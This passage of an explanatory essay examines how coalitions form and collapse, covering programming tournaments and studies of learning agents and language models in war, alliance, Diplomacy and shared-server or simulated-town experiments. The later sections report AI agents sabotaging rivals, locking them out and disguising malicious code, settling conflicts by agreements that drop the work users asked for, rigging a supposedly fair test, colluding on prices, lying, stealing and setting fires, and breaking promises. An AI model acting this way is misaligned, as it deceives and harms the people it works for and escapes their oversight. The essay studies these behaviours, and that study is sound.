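Each program's share of the points in one round determined its share of the copies in the next. A program could therefore grow only if others shrank, so the game was zero-sum, as Riker's size principle assumes.

### A signal that anyone could copy

A student called David used the class mailing list to organize a group whose programs would open with the signal 2, 0, 2. If the opponent did the same, they would share the points fairly. Otherwise, they would name 3 on every remaining turn. But David and two others entered programs that gave the signal and shared with outsiders as well as the group.

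After one round, the loyal members had fallen from 100 to about 98, Mowshowitz's program had risen to about 109, and the three traitors had about 130. The loyal members then died out. Mowshowitz and the traitors soon made up the whole pool, and David finished last of the four.

The table shows the average score per turn after the signal ends. These averages hold if outsiders keep alternating between 2 and 3 even when attacked, as Mowshowitz's program did for a long time.

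| | Against a loyal member | Against a traitor | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyal member** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Traitor** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Outsider** | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Attacking an outsider lowers a loyal member's score by 1 point a turn and the outsider's by 1.5. The attack gives loyal members an advantage only if the group is large enough for them to meet each other often. With these scores, loyal members increase relative to outsiders when there are more than two of them for every three outsiders, or more than 40 per cent of the pool if there are no traitors. A traitor scores at least as much as a loyal member against every opponent, and scores more for as long as any outsiders survive.

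Suppose 13 of the 30 students join the alliance. If all 13 are loyal, they can take over despite the 17 outsiders. If three of them cheat, the remaining ten are two short of the twelve they need. Mowshowitz likewise thought that about two more loyal members would have let the group wipe out everyone else.

Members could recognize one another by the signal, but it could not show how a program treated outsiders. Each pair played separately, and no program had a record of its opponent's other games.

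### A pact that checked its members' code

In 2020 a user of the online forum LessWrong organized a new version of the game. The rules in *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) gave each program the round number and access to its opponent's source code, but still no information about earlier games or how many copies of each program were left.

An entrant called Vanilla_cabs proposed a group whose members would all enter the same program, CloneBot. CloneBot would compare an opponent's code with its own and treat the opponent as an ally only if the two matched. This is a simple use of what game theorists call program equilibrium. A member could no longer promise to attack outsiders and then enter a program that didn't, because the other clones would treat that program as an outsider. Comparing code also saved the points that members had lost in the earlier game, where they scored 4 instead of a possible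 7.5 during the three turns of signalling whenever they met.

The comparison did not cover the private section that each member wrote. This code would take over in round 90, when, under the pact, all members could compete freely. Vanilla_cabs presented this as an attraction, since members who cooperated to the end would only tie, and each wanted a chance to win.

On the river, a known last week of trade would destroy cooperation from the start. The code check was meant to prevent this by making it impossible to leave early, but members could still prepare for the break-up. Two of them wrote private sections that would keep cooperating with each other after round 90, until one would give the other all the points in round 150. So the coalition already contained a smaller one meant to outlast it, which is the danger that the theory of self-enforcing coalitions describes.

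An entrant called Measure stayed out of the pact. Measure called it a bad equilibrium and asked prospective members how surprised they would be if somebody got past the check, according to lsusr's report on the opening rounds, *The Darwin Game* (2020).

### The member who got past it

Ten people pledged to join the alliance. Eight entered clones, one entered nothing, and the tenth, Multicore, joined to betray the others. Multicore spent more than eight hours finding a way to make a different program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, pass as a clone.

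Others had considered doing the same. Taleuntum later admitted planning to exploit an early flaw in the check, but stayed loyal after Vanilla_cabs fixed it. Vanilla_cabs had known about the flaw and left it in to test the three or so members who saw the code early. Only one reported it. Vanilla_cabs did not fully trust that member either, because of an earlier request that turned out to be honest, so the group made little use of the person most willing to help it find other weaknesses.

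EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with the clones as faithfully as they cooperated with one another, but it broke the agreement to fight outsiders. From round 10 the clones became steadily more aggressive towards everyone else, while the mimic went on cooperating with most programs on both sides. According to a comment on an earlier run, published in *The Darwin Game*, the clones and the outsiders wore each other down while the mimic pulled ahead. Multicore benefited by staying out of a fight that the other allies carried on.

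According to the official results in *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020), MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, but EarlyBirdMimicBot had taken the lead by round 40. No clone survived to round 90, so the planned showdown never took place. By round 1,208, every program except EarlyBirdMimicBot had died out.

Even without the mimic, the group might have lost, because it was probably too small to benefit from turning hostile. Its eight clones made up only 15 per cent of the 54 programs, far below the 40 per cent that a hostile group seems to need, based on the table. The clones attacked on a timetable because their code could read the round number but not the size of the group. During the earlier run, Multicore remarked in *The Darwin Game* that without enough members, the clones' growing hostility would hurt them more than their opponents. Multicore wondered who would have won without the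 mimic, and since lsusr published the code, anyone could rerun the tournament to find out.

### Two runs with errors

Before the official tournament, lsusr ran the game twice with errors. In one of these runs, in which lsusr disqualified a program by mistake, the mimic took the lead between rounds 20 and 30, and all eight clones were dead by round 60. This agrees with the official result but adds little independent evidence, because the official tournament used almost the same programs.

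*The Mutant Game* (2020) reports that the group won the other run, in which the game engine had two errors. The engine gave each program its own last move labelled as the opponent's, and it always gave the round number as 0. The first error disrupted the outsiders' attempts to coordinate. The clones could still recognize each other from their code, though they split the 500 points in each game 300 to 200 instead of equally. By round 30, the eight clones and the mimic held more than 99 per cent of the pool, and the last outsider died in round 46.

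Because of an error, the round number never changed, so the clones never reached the stage at which they were programmed to become aggressive. They apparently took over by cooperating better than anyone else. This is only weak evidence that the planned attacks were a mistake, because the error that helped the clones also crippled their rivals.

Because the round number was stuck at 0, the pact never reached its end date and stayed in force until the end. Its members still eliminated one another. When two clones met, their private sections and the round number determined which one got the larger share, 300 points. Since the round number never changed, the same clone got the larger share every time those two met. If two such programs start in equal numbers and have the pool to themselves, the favoured one outnumbers the other by eight to one after ten rounds.

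In the actual run, most clones had an advantage over some members and a disadvantage against others, so the process took much longer. The mimic died in round 243, and Taleuntum's CliqueZviBot was the only program left after round 247. A small, permanent inequality in how the members shared their gains was enough to eliminate the rest of the group without any betrayal, because a program survived only by keeping its share of the copies.

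### Programs that sacrificed themselves

A group of programs doesn't have this problem if they all belong to one team that cares only about its best result. In 2004, the organizers of a prisoner's dilemma competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work invited researchers to enter several programs each. A team from the University of Southampton won with programs that could "recognise and collude with one another" (University of Southampton, 2004).

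The team explained its method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it as either the team leader or an ordinary member. From then on:

- an ordinary member cooperated with other ordinary members;
- it also cooperated with the leader, which defected and collected 5 points a turn while the member got nothing;
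- it defected against all outsiders;
- the leader, when it met an outsider, played tit for tat.

Up to one move in ten could misfire in this kind of tournament, so a program might fail to recognize a teammate. The team solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines. It also gave the leader and the ordinary members different codes to make it harder for a rival to exploit the ordinary members by accident.

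Rogers and colleagues found that a team making up less than 15 per cent of the field was usually enough. To see what each program gets, take a team of 15 in a field of 100, and suppose that all the outsiders cooperate with one another and with the leader. Ignoring errors and the opening moves, the average scores per turn are:

| | Average score per turn |
|---|---|
| Team leader | 3.3 |
| Outsider | 2.7 |
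| Ordinary team member | 1.3 |
| Whole team, leader included | 1.4 |

The team produces the winner even though its average score is about half that of the outsiders. Bertram (2004) reported the result in *Iterated PD*, a post on a group blog, and the economist John Quiggin objected that whether the team had won depended on the measure used. The strategy fails on average score and makes sense only if the prize goes to the highest individual score.

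*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered colluding programs of their own, gives the scores for the 2004 league without errors. Southampton's programs took the first three places, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside the team scored 100,611. Southampton had 112 of the 223 entries, although Slany and Kienreich were not sure that all 112 colluded.

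The size of the lead also suggests that they did not all serve the same leader. In a game of 200 turns, a leader could score about 1,000 points against an ordinary member, while an outsider would score about 200. Each ordinary member could therefore add up to 800 points to the leader's lead over a rival, and about 21 of them would account for the 16,446-point gap.

Collusion worked again in 2005. Southampton won the event with errors for a second time, and a program by Slany and Kienreich, with 20 helpers, won the event without errors. These repeated wins are stronger evidence for colluding teams than the LessWrong tournament provides for any conclusion, but the format let one person enter many programs.

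A ban on teams would be hard to enforce. In a 2005 league that allowed only one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed two poor performers letting the winner exploit them and suspected collusion. They then found that the same two programs also let Slany and Kienreich's own entry exploit them, without any arrangement. The winner and Slany and Kienreich's entry both had methods for recovering from mutual defection, and these methods happened to trigger the two programs' weakness. Slany and Kienreich also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

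### Traitors whom nobody could punish

Neither Darwin Game shows how a coalition would deal with a traitor it had found. In the college class, group members were furious and complained on the message board, but they couldn't change their programs. In 2020, each clone had only one test for treachery, and the mimic passed it. So the collective retaliation that might have deterred Multicore was impossible, whereas human allies can at least stop helping a partner who lets them down.

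The entrants were also unusual, because they had chosen to play for fun on a forum where plotting was part of the appeal. Multicore could betray the group without losing anything outside the tournament. Many of the opponents were deliberately silly programs that lsusr had added. *The 2021 Less Wrong Darwin Game* (2021) was a different game, in which species foraged for plants and sometimes ate each other, so it did not repeat the test.

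Mowshowitz guessed that if his class had played again, with no pressure from outside the game, the students would have trusted each other too little to form a coalition. If outside pressure had been possible, he expected them to try using it to enforce the pact.

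## Do learning agents and language models follow the sequence in games of war and alliance?

In the Darwin Games, people decided in advance whether their programs would keep the pact. A *learning agent* instead finds its own strategy by playing many games and repeating whatever earned it more reward, a method called reinforcement learning. A language model reads the rules and chooses a move, usually without practice. Researchers have had both play games of alliance and war.

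### Alliances between learning agents

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player either gives one of her original chips to another player or throws it away. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, split equally in a tie. If all three players throw their chips away, each gets 1/3. If two players exchange chips instead, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

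Ada and Ben could shut out Cato in this way, but each would be tempted to accept a chip and give nothing back. The game also has a known last turn, when a player gains nothing by giving a chip. That removes the reason to give one on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Three learning agents soon stopped giving chips.

The agents learned to cooperate with a partner that already returned favours, but two learning agents could not teach each other to return them. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied its partner's gifts, the partner learned to give, and the two shut out the third player.

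The agents learned to form alliances once they could sign binding contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner and propose what each of them would do. If two agents made the same proposal, both had to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts regularly shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and their rewards kept shifting during training.

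The researchers also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent had six turns to keep its promise and received a penalty as large as the whole prize if it failed. Agents formed alliances under this rule too, but the researchers had to push them to sign during training. Otherwise, agents that were still moving almost at random would have broken their contracts, been penalized and learned never to sign. In both versions an outside authority enforced the agreement, and the river traders have no such authority.

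*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies broken promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of the supply centres on a map of Europe. Players can negotiate before each turn, but their agreements aren't binding. They then all move at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies can take places that neither could take alone.

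The researchers took agents that had learned to play without talking and gave them a way to agree on their next moves. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. When agreements were not binding, agents that broke them won almost three times as often as those that always kept them.

When most of the agents retaliated against cheats, simple cheats lost this advantage and won less often than agents that kept their word. A cheat that adapted to the threat did best by breaking agreements very rarely, and it still had a slight advantage. Retaliating also worsened the results of the agents that did it, so agents that continued to learn might stop retaliating. Because the researchers built the retaliation into the agents, the experiment shows that retaliation can deter cheating, but not that agents would learn to retaliate by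 themselves.

### When language models start a war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether language models would start a war. Two copies of the same model played each other. In every period, each copy chose to attack or do nothing, without seeing the other's choice. Any attack ended the game.

The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but the players knew only that its length was unknown.

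Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time to test three predictions:

- Adding a third player tests the claim that a world with several powers is less stable than a world with two.
- Announcing that there will be exactly ten periods tests whether cooperation unravels backwards from a known end.
- Letting players send public messages tests whether promises that bind nobody can still reassure an opponent.

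Four models each played 20 games under each set of rules, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end after ten periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

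All three changes had the predicted effect on average, but the models differed greatly. Under the basic rules, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none.

Part of this gap may arise because the prompt did not say whether players would earn the reward for peace once or in every period. Attacking is better whatever the opponent does if they earn it once, but peace can be worth keeping if they earn it in every period. With Ada and Ben's payoffs, and nothing to earn after a war, lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − δ) and an attack on a peaceful partner is worth 5, so peace is at least as good as attacking when δ is at least 2/5.

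The models' written reasoning suggests that they read the rules differently. GPT-5 chose to attack in the first period because this was sure to avoid the worst payoff. Sonnet wrote that an attack would give up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single best one.

A third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because any of the three can start it. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75 per cent of two-player games, the rate expected if each copy attacked half the time. With three copies attacking at that rate, 87.5 per cent of games would end in war. The same calculation for all four models predicts that the average war rate would rise from 65 per cent with two players to about 71 per cent with three. The actual three-player average was 81.3 per cent, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars with two players to six in 20 games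 with three.

In 33 of the 65 three-player wars, all three players attacked at once. In another 18, two players attacked, but they had no way to agree on a plan or choose a target, so they were not a coalition.

When the players knew the game would last ten periods, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Chupilkin concludes that knowing when a game will end often makes conflict start earlier. But GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini played 60 of these games, and they usually attacked at once even without a known end. If they started all 60 of the immediate wars, the other 20 wars were in Sonnet's games, which stayed peaceful for almost seven periods on average, much longer than the pooled average.

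When players could send messages, the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33. The promises in those messages can't explain the fall, because players wrote their first message when they chose their first move, before they had read anything from the other side. Perhaps the models became more cooperative because they knew they could communicate, or because they had to write something the opponent would read.

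Later messages could prevent little war, because only one war began after a peaceful first period, with or without messages. Some messages were still inventive. For example, one GPT-5 player suggested that either side should announce an attack a round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise.

### Retaliation and escalation

An attack ended Chupilkin's game, so the victim could not respond. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ada and Ben's game. Some of their opponents were programs that played generously, and others were designed to exploit a cooperative partner.

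Three of the five were *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and DeepSeek 33 points more often, but Olmo hardly distinguished between them. Llama and Gemma, the other two, were trained to follow instructions but did not reason at length, and they hardly distinguished between them either. Llama cooperated more often after an opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Two players like Llama would be unlikely to start a cycle of retaliation, but an opponent that kept defecting could exploit them indefinitely.

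In experiments with people, players often cooperate at first and defect as the end of the game approaches, and they defect earlier as they gain experience. Jung and colleagues examined when cooperation breaks down among models. They put five copies of a model in a group and had every pair repeatedly play ten-round games without identifying the opponent. The models did not always follow the human pattern. Some defected early, and others switched back and forth.

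In some groups, two of the five copies had instructions to keep cooperating even if others defected. The remaining three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were not.

Cooperation can fail when a model's calculation leaves out how its opponent will respond in the next round. Qwen3, for example, calculated that if its opponent cooperated with probability p, it would earn 3p by cooperating and 4p + 1 by defecting, which is always more.

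In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied escalation in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

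Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict moved faster when both sides' threats were credible. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew, and 18 of the 21 games ended in a knockout. These results look bad for deterrence, but every game began in a crisis, so they can't show how often a credible threat would have prevented one.

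Deadlines changed which model won. By Payne's percentages, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. The sample is small, but a model's record under one set of rules may be a poor guide to its record under another.

### An alliance under pressure from its strongest member

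Payne's players had no allies, but Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated an alliance whose strongest member puts pressure on a weaker one. Language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Canada and Russia for five rounds, in a dispute over American control of Greenland. They used eight models and counted four of the eight possible actions as escalation: military moves, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave the alliance.

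In the theory behind the simulation, an ally resists coercion only if it expects enough others to join in. Suppose that stopping the coercion is worth 4 to each ally that helps, staying quiet is worth 1, and resistance brings a total loss of 10, split equally among those who take part. With two partners, an ally would gain 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, which is less than 1, so it stays quiet. With three partners, it would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it joins.

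Adl and Williams expected escalation to rise if Russia acted as a spoiler, because the allies would lose confidence in one another. Instead, escalatory actions fell from 22.2 per cent of all actions to 16.1 per cent in the English-language games. They suggest that the visible troublemaker led the other players to show restraint and appeal to institutions. This would fit Coser's idea that an outside threat can unite a group.

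However, the result is weak evidence about allies' willingness to retaliate. Russia took part in every game and only its instructions changed, so the games don't compare an alliance that has an outside opponent with one that doesn't. The figures also seem to cover all six players, so they mix Russian moves and American pressure with the allies' responses. Russia made a sixth of the moves, so its escalation rate would have had to fall by about 37 percentage points to account for the whole difference, which seems unlikely for a player instructed to cause trouble.

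Another problem with the data is that Adl and Williams classified 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as probably the output of a stand-in program rather than a language model, yet the size of their sample implies that they kept those games in the comparison.

Games that opened with a military move tended to become more aggressive, while games that opened with an offer tended to stay cooperative. This suggests that aggression provoked more aggression, but the same pattern could arise if some combinations of models and instructions were aggressive throughout.

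### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy gives allies a reason to betray each other near the end, because only one player can own a majority of the supply centres. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) examined language models playing the full game, including negotiation in ordinary language. The models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend someone or stay neutral.

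They also betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players. This would be expected if players drop allies they no longer need, since neighbours are natural allies early in the game and competitors later. But neighbours also have more opportunities to attack each other throughout the game. Researchers would need to compare how often a player betrays the same ally early on and when one of them is close to winning to distinguish between these explanations.

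A language model may promise support and then break the promise only because it failed to work out the right order. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the language models tested could win a very easy version of Diplomacy with no opponents to negotiate with. The benchmark measures skill and does not test any step from defection to break-up, but it shows that incompetence is a serious alternative explanation for broken promises by models of that period.

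In *AI Finds a Way* (2026), a player called Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus, an earlier and more specialized agent that Meta built for a version of Diplomacy without talking. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home centres early on, which players often treat as an act of war. It finished in a very strong position. One person's memory of one game can't show whether such moves usually work, and this move came long before victory.

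### What happens after a coalition wins

None of these studies follows a winning coalition after its victory. In most of them, the rules end the game too early or leave no coalition to follow.

| Study | Step it tests | Where the game stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Forming an alliance | The chips run out and the winners share the prize automatically |
| Kramár and colleagues | Defection and retaliation | The Diplomacy game ends |
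| Chupilkin | The start of open conflict | Somebody attacks, or ten periods pass |
| Jung and colleagues | Defection and retaliation | A fixed number of rounds ends, with nobody eliminated |
| Payne | Escalation between two enemies | One side wins, without allies |
| Adl and Williams | Allies' response to coercion | Five rounds end |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Defection between temporary allies | The Diplomacy game ends |

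The Greenland simulation comes closest to showing the break-up of a dominant coalition, because a powerful member turns on a weaker one. But the players had not recently won anything together, and the dispute was already under way when the simulation began.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Language models could play Ke and colleagues' game, in which two allies who defeat a third player choose whether to split the prize or fight for it. If the winners then kept their gains and played on, researchers could also see whether the prospect of future cooperation restrained them. In Diplomacy, players may betray an ally just before the end only because the rules allow one winner. A game that let allies win together would remove that incentive and show whether players tend to turn on their partners anyway.

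### The wording of the prompt and familiar stories about war

The wording of the instructions can change the results more than the strategic situation does. When Adl and Williams presented American coercion as a real possibility in the instructions, the escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. When they stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the rate was 10.9 per cent. The gap of about 18 points between these two framings is three times the difference that Russia's role made.

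Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3, in a single sentence, that the best move in one round might not lead to the highest total score. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, so its earlier failure to cooperate did not mean that it was incapable of reciprocity. The same reminder did not help Llama.

Chupilkin did not test different wordings of the prompt. He argues that there is no natural set of all possible prompts to sample from, and that the comparisons between treatments held for each model. These arguments support the comparisons reasonably well but do little to support the 65 per cent war rate, which could change considerably if the prompt explained whether players earn the reward for peace again in every period.

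Models may also repeat what they have read. Their training text includes histories of wars and explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. When Gemini learned that Chupilkin's game would last ten periods, it wrote that it would "use backward induction" and concluded that it should attack from the start. This is the textbook answer, but people often play differently. The result shows that the model can apply a well-known argument, but it is less convincing as independent evidence that cooperation would collapse in a situation no textbook describes.

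The risk is greater when the scenario resembles real events. Payne based his rival powers loosely on the Cold War, and Adl and Williams used real countries in a current dispute. A model told to play Russia may choose what Russia usually does in the model's training text, regardless of the payoffs. Adl and Williams acknowledge this and treat their results as patterns in how the models behave in particular roles, rather than as predictions about governments.

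Researchers could test whether the models respond to the story or the incentives by changing one at a time. They could keep Chupilkin's payoffs but describe the game as a choice between two colours, or keep the language of war but make peace the best choice whatever the opponent does. A model that stopped attacking in the first case, or continued in the second, would be responding to the story. The models' written reasoning isn't enough by itself to show why they attack, because a model may give a familiar justification for a choice that has another cause.

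The agents in the Gifting game were not trained on text about war or alliances, so their failure to form alliances without contracts came from the rewards and the way they learned. A language model may have learned from its training text how people make and keep promises, so it might form alliances without contracts.

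## What happens when AI agents share a town or a server?

The players in Chupilkin's game could only attack or do nothing. Other researchers have put agents on a shared computer system or in a simulated town, where they have many more ways to help or obstruct one another.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told all three to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but gave each copy a different target programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

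Only one version could replace the original program, so the agents could not all carry out their orders. Much as the spiral model predicts, every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, even though no agent had cheated another. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' with increasingly aggressive methods. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised malicious code as someone else's.

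Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- *Force* means that an agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- *Passivity* means that all but one of the agents refused to go on.
- *Truce* means that all three agreed to a solution, such as standing down.
- *Not settled* means that none of these happened within the four hours.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not settled, with dozens unresolved |
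| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force first and a truce later |
| Mythos 5 | 98% truce, in some cases after force |

For Mythos 5, 98 per cent is about 118 of the 120 episodes, too many to explain by luck. But the figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before resolving the conflict, and concluded that more capable models can resort to force more quickly without being better at coordination.

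In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, a player who has eliminated a rival has no reason to bring it back. These agents brought rivals back anyway, perhaps because they cared about more than finishing the task. In many of the truces, they apologized, removed their hostile code and asked a human to step in. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

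In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. Powell had warned that someone who lost a prize by drawing lots might not honour the result, but the losing agents did. The contest was not quite as neutral as a lottery, because the eventual winner had looked for a test that would seem fair but favour its own language. The losers also gave up the work their users had asked for, under an agreement no user had approved.

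The researchers created this conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. A behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the design, but the experiment can't show how often such conflicts occur outside the laboratory. The researchers also didn't study alliances. Two agents could have allied against the third, but they would then have had to fight over which of their two languages to use. Ke and colleagues' theory suggests that such an alliance is hardly worth forming.

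A pricing experiment in the same publication shows that agents can form a coalition quickly when it is profitable. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. But this coalition included all the sellers, so it had no rivals. And in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all defected at the same time.

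### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World*, published in May 2026, reports a much longer experiment by Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents. The company set up five identical towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. A different model controlled all the agents in each of the first four towns, and the fifth had a mixture of the four models.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's research paper, describes the rules. Each agent started with three credits, which it could spend to restore its energy, and died if its energy reached zero. To earn more credits, agents presented their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also punch one another, steal up to ten credits at a time, or set fire to a building, which closed it for four hours. All three acts were crimes under the rules, but agents could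 still commit them. Passing a new law or removing an agent required 70 per cent of the votes.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

A town's crime rate did not determine whether its agents survived. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but all the Gemini agents survived while all the Grok agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so a punch could not kill a rival, although a theft might leave the victim with too few credits to recover.

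Agents in the Grok town did retaliate. On the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor, which punched back at once. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor told Flora to return double or face a "town-wide conflict bounty", apparently a threat to reward others for attacking Flora. Akkil and colleagues report that chains of punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out.

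If other agents had accepted Anchor's offer, that would have been collective retaliation, but such offers seem to have rarely worked. Akkil and colleagues compared offers with the records of payments and votes, and found that agents in the Grok town made about 25 attempts to buy votes and five to pay somebody to harm or pressure a third agent. Across all five towns, only two vote deals and no payments for harming anyone went through. The comparison covered only paid help, so it would have missed an agent that joined a fight out of loyalty.

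The Claude town had defection without open conflict. Its agents asked other agents for credits, claiming to have run out when they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims, more than in any other town. This number overstates how often the agents lied, because one lie sent to five agents counts as five. No violence followed, perhaps because the other agents tolerated the lies or did not notice them.

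The instructions probably encouraged some of the fighting. Every agent had to maintain its influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, before adding that physical violence was criminal. Anchor's assigned role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and Flora's included using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". All the models received the same instructions, so the differences between towns are still some evidence about the models, but the totals are much weaker evidence of what agents would do in more peaceful roles.

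The figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI ran each version several times and says the general pattern was consistent, though the numbers varied. The paper is a company preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Emergence AI used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, including a version of Grok that does not reason before it answers. It does not claim to rank the models.

### The mixed town

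Two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents lived in the mixed town. According to Akkil and colleagues, two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, or 91 per cent. These counts are uncertain because the company's earlier report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, and the paper says in one place that Flora started 28 fires and in another that she started 56.

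Kade, one of the Claude agents, committed no violations in the Claude town but three in the mixed one. By the tenth day, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. But retaliation explains the difference just as well, because all three violations were against Flora, and nobody in the Claude town had given Kade anything to retaliate for.

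Grok agents were more peaceful in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that less violent neighbours restrained the Grok agents. Or fights may have ended sooner because a Grok agent had fewer neighbours likely to hit back. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles, and some of the other roles may have led to more violence in the Grok town.

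Crime in the mixed town rose steeply, then levelled off at the time when, according to Emergence AI, seven of the ten agents died. The paper raises the possibility that the agents had begun to restrain themselves, but the deaths also left fewer potential offenders and targets.

### The partnership of Flora and Mira

The best-known story from the experiment looks like the last step of the sequence, the break-up of a winning alliance. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese account, describes two Gemini agents that formed an alliance, took power, burned down public institutions and then fell out. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, they separated after one of them, Mira, expressed regret for the arson. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI quotes Mira's diary, where the agent called the vote "the only remaining act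 of agency that preserves coherence".

Press accounts differ on which town this happened in. A Romanian article, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, places the pair in the Gemini town, while Huxiu places them in the mixed one. All five towns had a Flora and a Mira, so the names do not identify the town. The pair must have lived in the mixed town, unless the company took the story from a different run than the one it reported. In the reported run, all ten agents in the Gemini town were alive at the end, so its Mira survived. The mixed town lost seven agents, and its Flora and Mira started nearly all the fires.

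The two agents probably never controlled the town. They were two out of ten and could not pass a law by themselves. Little more than half of the votes cast in the mixed town were in favour, and a proposal needed 70 per cent to pass. Akkil and colleagues also caught Flora announcing that a new article of the constitution was in force when the town had rejected it. An agent in charge of the town would have had less need to lie about that. The pair could burn buildings, but other agents could still refuse to do what the pair wanted.

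The end of the partnership also differs from what Ben and Cato might do to Dora. No account describes a quarrel over spoils, and Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. The proposal must therefore already have been close to the required 70 per cent. If all ten agents were still alive, six others, including the proposer, had voted for it. This looks more like a town punishing an offender, with the offender's consent, than a winner expelling an ally to take its share.

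### The second experiment

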